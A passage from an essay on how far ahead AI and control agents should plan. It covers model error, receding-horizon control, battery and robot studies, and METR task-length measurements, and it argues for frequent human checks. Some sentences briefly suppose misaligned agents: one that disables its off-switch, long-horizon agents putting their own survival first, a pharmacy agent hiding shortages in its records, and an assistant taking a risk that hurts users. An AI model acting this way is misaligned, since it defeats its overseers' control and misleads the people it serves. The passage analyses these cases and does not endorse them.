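This extreme result probably depends on how the problems were built. Every action scatters the agent at random over half of the states, so the effect of any one choice fades within a few steps and the agent gains little by looking further ahead. A pharmacy's order, by contrast, stays on the shelf for weeks. The choice of horizon also made only a modest difference in a related test on the same kind of problem, where average total reward stayed between about 70 and 82 points. The results are therefore better evidence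 for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Another experiment used RockSample, a problem in which a robot explores a map and collects valuable rocks. The agent had a perfect simulator but too little computing time to explore every possibility, so it judged each action from a limited number of simulated futures. Looking ahead an intermediate number of steps again earned the most reward, and the best number of steps rose as the simulations increased from 5,000 to 20,000 and 100,000. A short horizon can therefore help when an agent lacks computing time rather than data.

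A designer who doesn't know the true model can't calculate the best horizon, but can estimate it by *cross-validation*. The designer splits the records into three parts, builds a model from two of them and plans with several values of γ. A second model, built from the remaining part, is then used to score each policy over the true evaluation horizon. After repeating this for each part, the designer keeps the γ with the best average score. Over 10,000 random problems, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every dataset size, while no single γ did well at all of them. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores are biased when there are few records, because a model built from so little data looks less random than the real world and may score short-sighted policies too highly.

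### Problems that lose little from a short horizon

The first term of the bound is a worst case for the reward lost by ignoring what lies beyond the horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) looked for problems in which this loss is much smaller, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a problem with states, actions and rewards. They assumed an accurate model, so the short horizon had no model errors to protect against and any loss came from short-sightedness alone.

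Two of the properties they identified are *value-function variation* and *action variation*. Value-function variation is the largest difference in value between any two states. If it is small, the agent's future is about equally good wherever it ends up. Action variation measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If it is zero, actions have no lasting effects, and an agent that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing. A pharmacist choosing between two brands of a plentiful painkiller is close to this case, but an agent that orders stock is not, because today's order affects what is on the shelf next week.

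*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends this analysis to agents that can't see the whole state. A pharmacy agent sees its stock but not how many people in the city are coming down with flu, so two very different situations may look identical to it. The value of each observation is an average over the situations the agent can't tell apart, so values differ less between observations than between the underlying situations. The agent's actions also have less predictable effects on what it will see next. Both kinds of variation therefore tend to fall, which reduces how much the agent loses by using a short horizon.

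This is a reason to expect shorter horizons to suit real problems, where agents rarely see everything. The reason is weak because, as Lefebvre and Durand note, their bound on value-function variation is often loose. It also depends on the agent's policy remaining nearly as good as one based on the full state. A shorter horizon can't make up for missing the information the agent most needs.

### Compounding errors and horizons that vary

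Many agents plan by simulation. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the state after it. Each prediction starts from the errors of the one before, so small errors can build up into large ones (*compounding model error*). A planner can make this worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a program searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward may pick one whose reward exists only because of a mistake in the model.

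A model's errors are rarely the same everywhere, so a single horizon will be too long in some states and too short in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a map of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. A method that always simulated the same number of steps failed to learn. Their method simulated further where the model was accurate, and it did better than both the fixed method and an agent that used no model.

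Their method treats model error as if it were a reward. Whenever the agent acts, it compares the predicted next state with the real one, and the gap is that step's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then estimates E(s, h), the total error to expect over the next h steps from state s. The agent combines predictions made over different distances and gives each distance the weight

$$w(h \mid s) \propto e^{-E(s,h)/\tau}$$

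where τ sets how strongly errors count against a distance. If the model is perfect, all distances get equal weight. If it is hopeless, all of the weight goes to h = 0, and the agent doesn't simulate at all. In a pharmacy, this could give each drug its own planning horizon. The method needs the agent to visit a state often enough to learn how bad the model is there, so it offers little protection in situations the agent has never met.

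The agent doesn't ignore what happens after the simulation ends. It adds a learned estimate of all later reward, called a *value estimate*:

$$\underbrace{r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_h}_{\text{from the simulation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^h\, V(s_h)}_{\text{value estimate}}$$

Most recent planning programs also simulate the future step by step only up to a point, then rely on a rough estimate of the rest. An agent with a short simulation therefore still takes distant consequences into account, so evidence that short simulations help does not show that agents decide better when they ignore the distant future.

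The value estimate also has errors, and a short simulation relies on it more than a long one does. At γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 simulated steps and less than 1% after 500. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that longer simulations can therefore be better, the reverse of the usual advice. They trained agents only on recorded data, partly by letting them practise in models learned from it. To measure uncertainty, they trained 100 models and checked how much the models' predictions disagreed. A simulation stopped when the disagreement exceeded the highest level found in the recorded data. In most tasks, at least a quarter of the simulations ran for 64 steps or more, and in some tasks for more than 500.

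When the researchers stopped simulations earlier, the average score on 12 datasets from simulated walking, running and hopping robots fell from 80.1 with the loosest limit to 22.5 with the strictest. The short simulations relied on value estimates that were far too optimistic, and an agent that learns only from old records can't discover the error by trying actions out.

The result doesn't show that long simulations are better in general. Rival methods that combine short simulations with a penalty for unfamiliar actions did about as well on the same datasets, where the best of them scored 83.6. On a set of maze tasks, the best rival scored 64.9, against 28.8 for the long simulations. But a short horizon is evidently only one way to cope with an inaccurate model. Certainty-equivalence planning, the method in the 2015 experiments, ignores uncertainty, so it can benefit more from a short horizon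 than a planner that accounts for it.

### Tests on recent world models

*HaM-World* (2026) directly tests the planning horizon. Its world model controls simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole and a two-legged "cheetah" that runs. The planner simulates many sequences of actions, adds a value estimate to each, carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. It normally plans 6 steps ahead. The researchers changed only the number of steps in the trained models. The table shows the total reward.

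| Task | 6 steps | Best result | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, reward was lower than at 6 on three of the four tasks, and on the finger task it fell by 86%. The model's prediction errors grew over this range. On the running task, the squared error rose from 1.2 after 3 steps to 9.5 after 20.

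Model error may not explain the whole decline. The planner tried the same number of action sequences at every horizon, but there are far more possible 20-step plans than 6-step plans, so it may have searched the longer ones less thoroughly. Each step is also only a fraction of a second of movement, so the results don't show how many days ahead a hospital should plan.

Measuring how well a model predicts a single step can mislead designers about how far ahead it should plan, as Singh (2026) found in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. He tested three versions of a world model on a task in which a dot must move between two rooms through a door. Their one-step errors were 83%, 41% and 12% of the error made by assuming that nothing moves. When the goal was 25 frames ahead in a recorded journey, success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94% of attempts. When the goal was 100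 frames ahead, the least accurate version reached it in 54% of attempts, and the other two in only 12% and 20%. Those two overshot, and on average they finished farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random.

This was one toy task with three versions of a model and 50 attempts each. Every plan covered only 25 steps, so long simulations can't be the whole reason for the failures. Still, a similar reversal appears in *HaM-World*, whose model predicts better than its rival TD-MPC2 at 3 and 5 steps but worse at 20 steps on all four tasks. To know how far a model can plan, a designer has to test it over that distance.

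#### Models that predict further

Several other tests from 2026 show useful horizons growing as models improve. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a model to jump many steps in one prediction, so errors had fewer chances to build up. On the two-room task with goals 100 steps away, success rose from 36% to 68%, although this figure uses whichever of three planners worked best. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a detailed model with one that takes larger time steps. The detailed model predicted better up to about one second ahead, and the coarser model predicted better beyond about a second and a half. Similarly, weather models with 24-hour steps stay accurate for longer than those with one-hour steps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot controllers, longer simulations gave better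 results throughout the range tested.

#### Language models that imagine their own actions

Language-model agents can also plan by simulation, describing in words what each action would lead to, but so far they seem to gain little from it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 1,590 decisions. When the agents saw the true result of each action before choosing, their accuracy rose by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points. When they had to simulate the results, it changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. The agents could use accurate information about the future, but their simulations only restated information they already had.

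Looking further ahead doesn't seem to make up for poor predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that a web-browsing agent called WebDreamer did worse as its simulations became longer. *ProAct* (2026) also reports that deeper reasoning often hurts agents when nothing ties it to real observations. But it adds that agents reasoning only one step ahead miss long-term consequences, and it proposes training agents on the results of real searches through an environment so they learn to look ahead accurately.

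Other people's choices make long simulations harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. An agent that used a language model to compare its possible moves benefited mainly when the model was also given the other players' moves. The models also mispredicted the effects of actions that nobody had taken.

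### What the result leaves out

The evidence supports the second premise in a limited form. Planning less far ahead can improve an agent's decisions on average when its model contains unintentional errors and the agent would otherwise trust the model completely.

Average results can hide disasters. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, rewards ranged from about 0 to 1 and no action could ruin the agent. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) presents a problem in which an action can ruin the agent. The agent may take 1 point at each of 11 steps, but taking any points triggers a single penalty just after its horizon ends. An agent that counts only the 11 steps takes every point. If the penalty is 1,000 points, it finishes at −989, while an agent that takes nothing finishes at 0. More data can't help, because the agent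 doesn't count the penalty even if it can predict it. A longer horizon would help here, but only if the model includes the danger. Even an agent that plans a year ahead may miss an accident that has never appeared in the records.

The experiments also judged each agent by the reward it was meant to maximise, so they can't show what happens if the designers chose the wrong reward. Better predictions would not stop a pharmacy agent from hiding shortages in its records.

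The case for a short horizon weakens as models improve. The best horizon grew with the amount of data in almost every random problem, and with enough data it would equal the evaluation horizon. Developers who shorten a system's horizon only to reduce its mistakes will therefore have a reason to lengthen it each time the model improves. If the short horizon also kept the system from pursuing harmful long-term plans, lengthening it would remove that protection as the system became better at carrying out such plans.

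## Re-planning at every step, and dangers just beyond the horizon

An agent that observes the world again before every action can notice that its last prediction was wrong and adjust. The third premise depends on this correction, which works only if errors show up in time. Control engineers have long experience with both the correction and its limit, because they have run chemical plants on constantly revised short plans since the 1970s.

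### The receding-horizon loop

Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out receding-horizon control as a loop. A controller that plans N steps ahead does the following:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It finds the N actions with the lowest total predicted cost, among those that respect the system's limits.
3. It carries out the first action and discards the rest.
4. It returns to step 1.

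The total predicted cost is

$$\ell(x_0,u_0)+\ell(x_1,u_1)+\dots+\ell(x_{N-1},u_{N-1})+F(x_N)$$

Here x_j is the predicted state after j steps, u_j is the action taken in that state, and ℓ is the penalty for a single step. F is an extra penalty on the plan's final state, which many controllers leave out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists receding-horizon control among the methods that agents built on language models can use to plan.

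The loop can control a system well even when its model is poor. Suppose the pharmacy agent believes patients need 10 boxes of a drug a day, when they need 12. Deliveries arrive the same morning, and the agent starts with 50 boxes in reserve and wants to end each day with 50. If it fixed its orders in advance, it would buy 10 boxes a day and run out after 25 days. If it instead counted the stock every morning and ordered enough, by its own estimate, to end the day with 50, it would end each day with 48. From the second day on it would order 12 boxes, which matches the real demand, even though it still believed demand was 10.

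The error stays small because the agent never acts on an old count for long. If it counted only on Mondays, the shortfall would grow to 14 boxes by the end of each week. If it counted daily but deliveries took three days, the shortfall would be 8 boxes, because four days of wrong predictions would pass before an order could take effect. Frequent re-planning therefore helps most when actions take effect quickly.

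### A car that looks two seconds ahead

None of this requires a short planning horizon, and one that is too short can cause a disaster that no amount of re-planning prevents.

Imagine a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a broken-down lorry. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Its planner looks two seconds ahead, which at this speed is 60 metres. Until the lorry is 60 metres away, no plan that the car considers includes a collision, so it has no reason to slow down. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the lorry at

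$$\sqrt{30^2-2\times 6\times 60}=\sqrt{180}\approx 13.4\ \text{m/s}$$

This is the best case, because a planner that dislikes braking will brake only as hard as the next two seconds require. If it re-plans continuously, each time choosing steady braking that just avoids a collision within two seconds, it brakes fully too late and hits the lorry at about 16 m/s. Its predictions were perfect throughout, but by the time the danger came within the horizon, the car could no longer avoid it.

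The same thing can happen in the pharmacy. If deliveries take three days and the agent counts only the next two, it counts the cost of an order but none of the benefit. It will never order anything, even though it re-plans every morning and sees the stock falling.

### Longer plans and safe endings

The simplest remedy is a longer horizon. Five seconds is enough for the car, because it can stop from 30 m/s in that time. But the right length depends on the conditions. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, so a horizon chosen for dry roads would be too short.

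Another remedy keeps the plan short and adds a *terminal constraint*, a condition on the state in which the plan ends. For example, the car might have to end every two-second plan in a state from which it can still stop on road that its sensors show to be clear. It then needs information about the road beyond the plan, but it doesn't have to plan what it will do there. If its sensors reach only 60 metres, it has to stay below about 26.8 m/s, the speed from which it can stop in that distance, so its poor foresight makes the trip a little slower.

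A *terminal cost* puts a price on bad endings instead of forbidding them. The planner can accept a risky ending if the benefit is large enough, so the price has to be right. Grüne gives a standard test for it. From every permitted end state x, there must be some fallback action u that leads to another permitted end state x′ and satisfies

$$F(x') \le F(x)-\ell(x,u)$$

In words, each fallback action must lower F by at least that action's cost. Summed over all later steps, this means F(x) is at least the total cost of relying on the fallback forever. So the planner can't underestimate the cost of what happens after its plan ends, though it may overestimate it.

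These conditions give engineers two guarantees. The first, *recursive feasibility*, is that a controller that starts with a valid plan will always have one. At each step, the controller can form a valid plan by taking the previous one, removing the action it has just carried out, and adding the fallback action at the end. The second guarantee is *stability*, which means that the system settles at its target and stays near it if it starts near it. The plan formed this way costs less than the previous one by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since the total can't fall below zero, the cost of each step has to shrink towards zero, which happens only at the target. Grüne credits a 2000 survey by Mayne and colleagues with what is probably the first systematic account of these conditions. *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006)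 describes a terminal cost combined with a terminal constraint as the usual way to guarantee stability.

A controller can also be stable without any end condition if it plans far enough ahead. How far depends on how expensive it is to bring the system back to its target. Let B be a number such that, from any state, the cheapest plan of any length costs at most B times the cheapest single step. In the simplest case of Grüne's formula, the system is stable if

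$$\alpha = 1-\frac{(B-1)^N}{B^{N-1}-(B-1)^{N-1}} > 0$$

and the controller's total cost over all time is then at most 1/α times the lowest possible. If B is 2, three steps are enough, and the cost is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible. If B is 5, the formula requires nine steps, and if B is 10, it requires 23.

This result assumes that the controller can always stay within its limits, which isn't true of the car. A car one metre from the lorry at 30 m/s hasn't broken any limit yet, but it soon will, whatever it does. Grüne notes that it is generally very hard to check whether a system has states like this. All of these guarantees also assume that the model is nearly accurate. When it isn't, engineers use a separate set of methods called robust control. A safe ending deals with what lies beyond the plan, but it doesn't make up for wrong predictions within the plan, such as an overestimate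 of how well the car can brake.

A good terminal cost can also weaken the safety argument for short horizons, because it makes the agent account for long-term consequences, as a value estimate does. In *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control*, Hu and Linnemann (2002) showed that their controller, which plans a limited number of steps, performs as well as one that plans forever if, near the target, its terminal cost exactly captures the value of everything that follows. If the agent in Saklakov's off-switch example planned a single step but valued its end state by the reward it could expect over its lifetime, it would disable the switch whenever a far-sighted agent would. A terminal constraint such as "able to stop" fits the safety argument better because it gives the agent no later reward to pursue.

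### How far ahead a battery should plan

Owners of large batteries make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. *How long is long enough?* gives them a test of whether a planning horizon is long enough, though for some prices no horizon is. The owner solves the scheduling problem twice, once with the battery as empty as possible at the end of the plan and once with it as full as possible. If both solutions leave the battery at the same level at the end of today, nothing after the plan's end can change what the owner should do today. If the levels differ, the gap limits how much the owner can lose by not planning further ahead.

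That test assumes the price forecasts are correct. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they are wrong. They generated two weeks of hourly prices at a time, some modelled on Estonian electricity markets, and gave the planner a new forecast every three hours. Forecast errors were larger for hours further ahead, and the researchers scaled them up or down. They tried 45 planning horizons for each of six batteries. The table shows the most profitable horizon, in hours, for the prices most like those in the day-ahead market, where traders buy electricity for the next day. An error level of 1 roughly matches real forecasts in that market, and a level of 10 matches a more volatile market that balances the grid at short notice.

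| Time to charge fully | Error 0.1 | Error 1 | Error 3 | Error 6 | Error 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 28 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

With the worst forecasts, the owner of an eight-hour battery should plan only five hours ahead, less time than the battery takes to fill. Jiang and colleagues also found that worse models called for shorter horizons in their random problems. The trend matters more than the exact numbers, since some of the longest horizons earned barely more than much shorter ones. But on some other price series, the best horizon rose slightly as the errors grew.

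The planner in this study treated its forecasts as correct, which tends to favour short horizons. Its mistakes also did little harm, since a battery that is empty at the wrong moment misses a sale and can be recharged the next night. The car can't undo a crash, so the same trend can't justify a two-second horizon for driving.

### How many actions to take before looking again

Re-planning at every step can be wasteful when changing course takes a lot of resources. A data centre that follows every new forecast, for example, may keep switching servers on and off. *Using Predictions in Online Optimization* (Chen, Comden and colleagues, 2016) analyses this trade-off with a method called *committed horizon control*. A planner looks w steps ahead and commits to the first v actions, where v can be anything from 1 to w. The method runs v such planners with staggered starting times and averages their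 choices. When v = 1, it is ordinary receding-horizon control.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with a planner that knows the whole future. In the simplest version of their result, the average extra cost per step is at most

$$\frac{2\beta D}{v}+\frac{2G}{v}\left(e_1+e_2+\dots+e_v\right)$$

β is the penalty for changing course, and D is the largest possible change. G measures how much a wrong prediction worsens the result, and e_k is the typical error of a prediction k steps ahead. The first term falls as the planner commits for longer, because it changes course less often. The second term is an average over the committed steps, so it rises with longer commitments if distant predictions are worse than near ones.

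Suppose βD is 10, G is 1, and the prediction error is 1 after one step and grows with the square root of the distance.

| Steps committed | Changing course | Wrong predictions | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The limit is lowest when the planner commits to 10 steps at a time. If the penalty for changing course were a hundredth as large, the limit would be lowest at a single step. If errors didn't grow with distance, the planner should commit to its whole plan. In numerical examples that Chen and colleagues chose to illustrate the theory, committing to an intermediate number of steps cut the loss by more than half. Like the bound on planning loss, these theoretical limits are upper bounds, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

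The prediction errors in this analysis are random. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (2015), an earlier study of such problems, proved that a planner can do well by looking a fixed number of steps ahead if errors are random, but needs to look ahead without limit if an opponent can choose them. A pharmacy agent that deals with a dishonest supplier may be closer to the second case.

#### Robots that act without looking

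Experience with robots seems to count against frequent re-planning. Many robots learn by copying human demonstrations, a method called *imitation learning*. Such a robot usually predicts a "chunk" of movements and carries out several of them, for up to a second, before it looks again. Robots that look after every movement often do worse, even though fresh information shouldn't hurt.

One explanation is that the robot reacts badly to its own mistakes. It has learned only from situations the human demonstrator reached, so a small error puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one, and the errors keep growing. If every look makes the deviation 10% larger, it grows 117-fold in 50 looks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent this exponential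 growth if the system is stable by itself, meaning that small disturbances fade without any reaction. Robot arms often have this property, because a fast inner controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. Without this stability, chunks don't guarantee that the growth stops, and the robot needs different training data. The paper shows that adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements helps, because the robot then also sees how to recover.

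Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found a stronger cause in their own experiments. People remember what they have just done, but most of these robots see only the last one or two camera images. A human may pause before gripping a table leg, or line it up twice. A robot that copies this can't tell how long it has paused or how often it has tried, so it may hover over the leg until time runs out. Carrying out a long chunk of actions before re-planning gets the robot past the point where it would get stuck.

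To test this, the researchers replaced the human with a program whose movements depended only on what the robot could see. Given at least 200 demonstrations, robots trained on the program did best, or very nearly best, when they looked again after every movement. When the researchers added pauses and repeated attempts to the program's movements, longer chunks became useful again. With only 100 demonstrations, even robots trained on the simple program did best with chunks of four movements, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues' explanation matters most when data is scarce.

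Longer memory removed most of the need for chunks. In one of the real-world tests, a robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 attempts.

| Images remembered | Looks after 2 movements | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

The gap between 75% and 90% is only three attempts out of 20, so it could be chance. The reversal between the first two rows is more convincing, because the same pattern appeared in a second real task and in four simulated ones.

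Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separated the effect of committing to a chunk of movements from the effect of using old information. Their robots chose a new movement at every step, but based it on an image from several steps earlier. Over 90 simulated tasks, these robots did at least as well as robots that carried out chunks. The demonstrators' movements were easiest to predict from an image about ten steps old, perhaps because people take time to react. In tasks where a fixed delay wasn't enough, robots with a randomly varied delay did as well as those using chunks. So the robots don't seem to benefit from commitment itself. Chunks compensate for weaknesses in how the robots learned, and a robot with enough data and memory does better when it looks often.

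### Taking risks near the end of the horizon

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when their limited budget runs out. Every reward or loss changes the budget, but the agent can't lose more than it has. A company with limited liability is in a similar position, because its owners keep the profits and leave the largest losses to its creditors.

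In their example, an AI assistant has a budget of points that represents a user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20, and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme answer. Suppose it has 10 points left and one more reply to give.

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
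|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant counts both bad results as a loss of 10, because that is all it has left. It therefore picks the extreme answer, which is worse for the user on average than the moderate one. When many replies are still to come, the assistant would also lose all its future rewards if the user walked away, so it first asks safe questions to build up patience and takes more risk later. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that low budgets lead to risk-taking when the horizon is short and to caution when it is long. In their calculations, the agent gave up the risky action when they extended its horizon from 100 to 200 steps.

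A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the worst result carried a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still count it as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that designers have to reward safer alternatives instead, which works only if some alternative can't lead to the same bad result. Their agents know all the probabilities, have a single resource and plan perfectly, so the results show what a short horizon encourages but not how often real systems behave this way. Long horizons also have a drawback, because an agent with a lot to lose by stopping will put survival first, which is the motive that short horizons are meant to remove.

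The car and the assistant both ignore harm that occurs after their plans end. Re-planning more often doesn't help either of them, but a suitable end condition would. The car has to be able to stop at the end of its plan, and the assistant has to count the whole loss, including the part that exceeds its budget. Control engineering therefore supports committing to only a short part of each plan, provided that the whole plan ends in a safe state.

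The difficult part is defining a safe ending. For the car, it follows from the speed and the brakes. For the pharmacy, it might be enough stock to last until an emergency delivery arrives. There is no comparable formula for an AI agent that sends emails, edits records and signs contracts. Some of its actions, such as sending a patient's file to the wrong address, are irreversible as soon as it takes them.

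## Shorter tasks and more frequent checks for AI agents

When nobody can say in advance which endings are safe, designers can make an agent stop at intervals and wait while a person or another program checks its work. This shortens the task length, which is the time the agent works alone. Frequent re-planning can't replace these checks, because the agent that misread the situation also makes the new plan. If the pharmacy agent confuses boxes with tablets, it will repeat the mistake every morning until a pharmacist looks at the orders.

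The benefit of frequent checks depends on how quickly agents go wrong when they work alone and how many of their mistakes a reviewer catches.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measurements come from METR, whose time horizon rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks in research and software engineering, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person who was new to the project. METR runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

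$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

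Horizons have since grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contained few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

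In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

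Errors in those times matter more for the horizons than for the trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If the measured horizon were 16 hours, the true one could be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

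Agents do worse on the work people actually give them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often the company's coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 23% and 13% in March. The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

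In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) compared such internal data with estimates based on METR's measurements. For tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, so a manager who sets review intervals from METR's figures alone will probably make them too long.

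### From success half the time to success almost always

A pharmacy can't rely on an agent that succeeds half the time. METR doesn't publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate it instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant failure rate. For each minute that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing. Success then declines with task length as radioactivity declines with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

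$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

We would expect this pattern if a task were a long chain of steps, each with the same small chance of making the whole task fail. By this formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours and 99% on tasks of about 14 minutes.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. A later analysis of METR's data found that the failure rate was lower for later parts of a task than for earlier ones, and that this held for every model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

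$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/h)^k}$$

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. For AI agents, k is about 0.6, and for the people who attempted METR's tasks, about 0.37. A k below 1 means an agent does better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The table shows the difference for a 16-hour horizon.

| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, k = 0.6 |
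|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The 50-second estimate is too uncertain to rely on. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this new formula and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would be roughly 17 minutes here. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows how long a task can be before agents stop completing it this reliably.

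Separate evidence suggests that agents are less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If a manager splits each half-hour assignment into six five-minute ones, the agent may therefore fail each short assignment almost as often as it failed the long one, which would mean nearly six times as many failures.

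### Cutting a long task into parts

Suppose the pharmacy wants to move its stock records into a new database, a job that would take a programmer 16 hours, and its agent has a 16-hour horizon. The agent has a 50% chance of getting the whole job right. If the manager divides the job into 16 one-hour parts and nobody checks them, nothing improves. With a constant failure rate, each part has a 95.8% chance of success, and all 16 have to succeed:

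$$0.958^{16} \approx 0.50$$

Now suppose someone reviews each part, catches nine in ten of the failures and has those parts redone correctly. The chance that a part stays wrong falls from 4.2% to 0.42%:

$$(1-0.0042)^{16} \approx 0.93$$

The whole gain comes from the check, and its size depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches only half of them raises the success rate to 71%.

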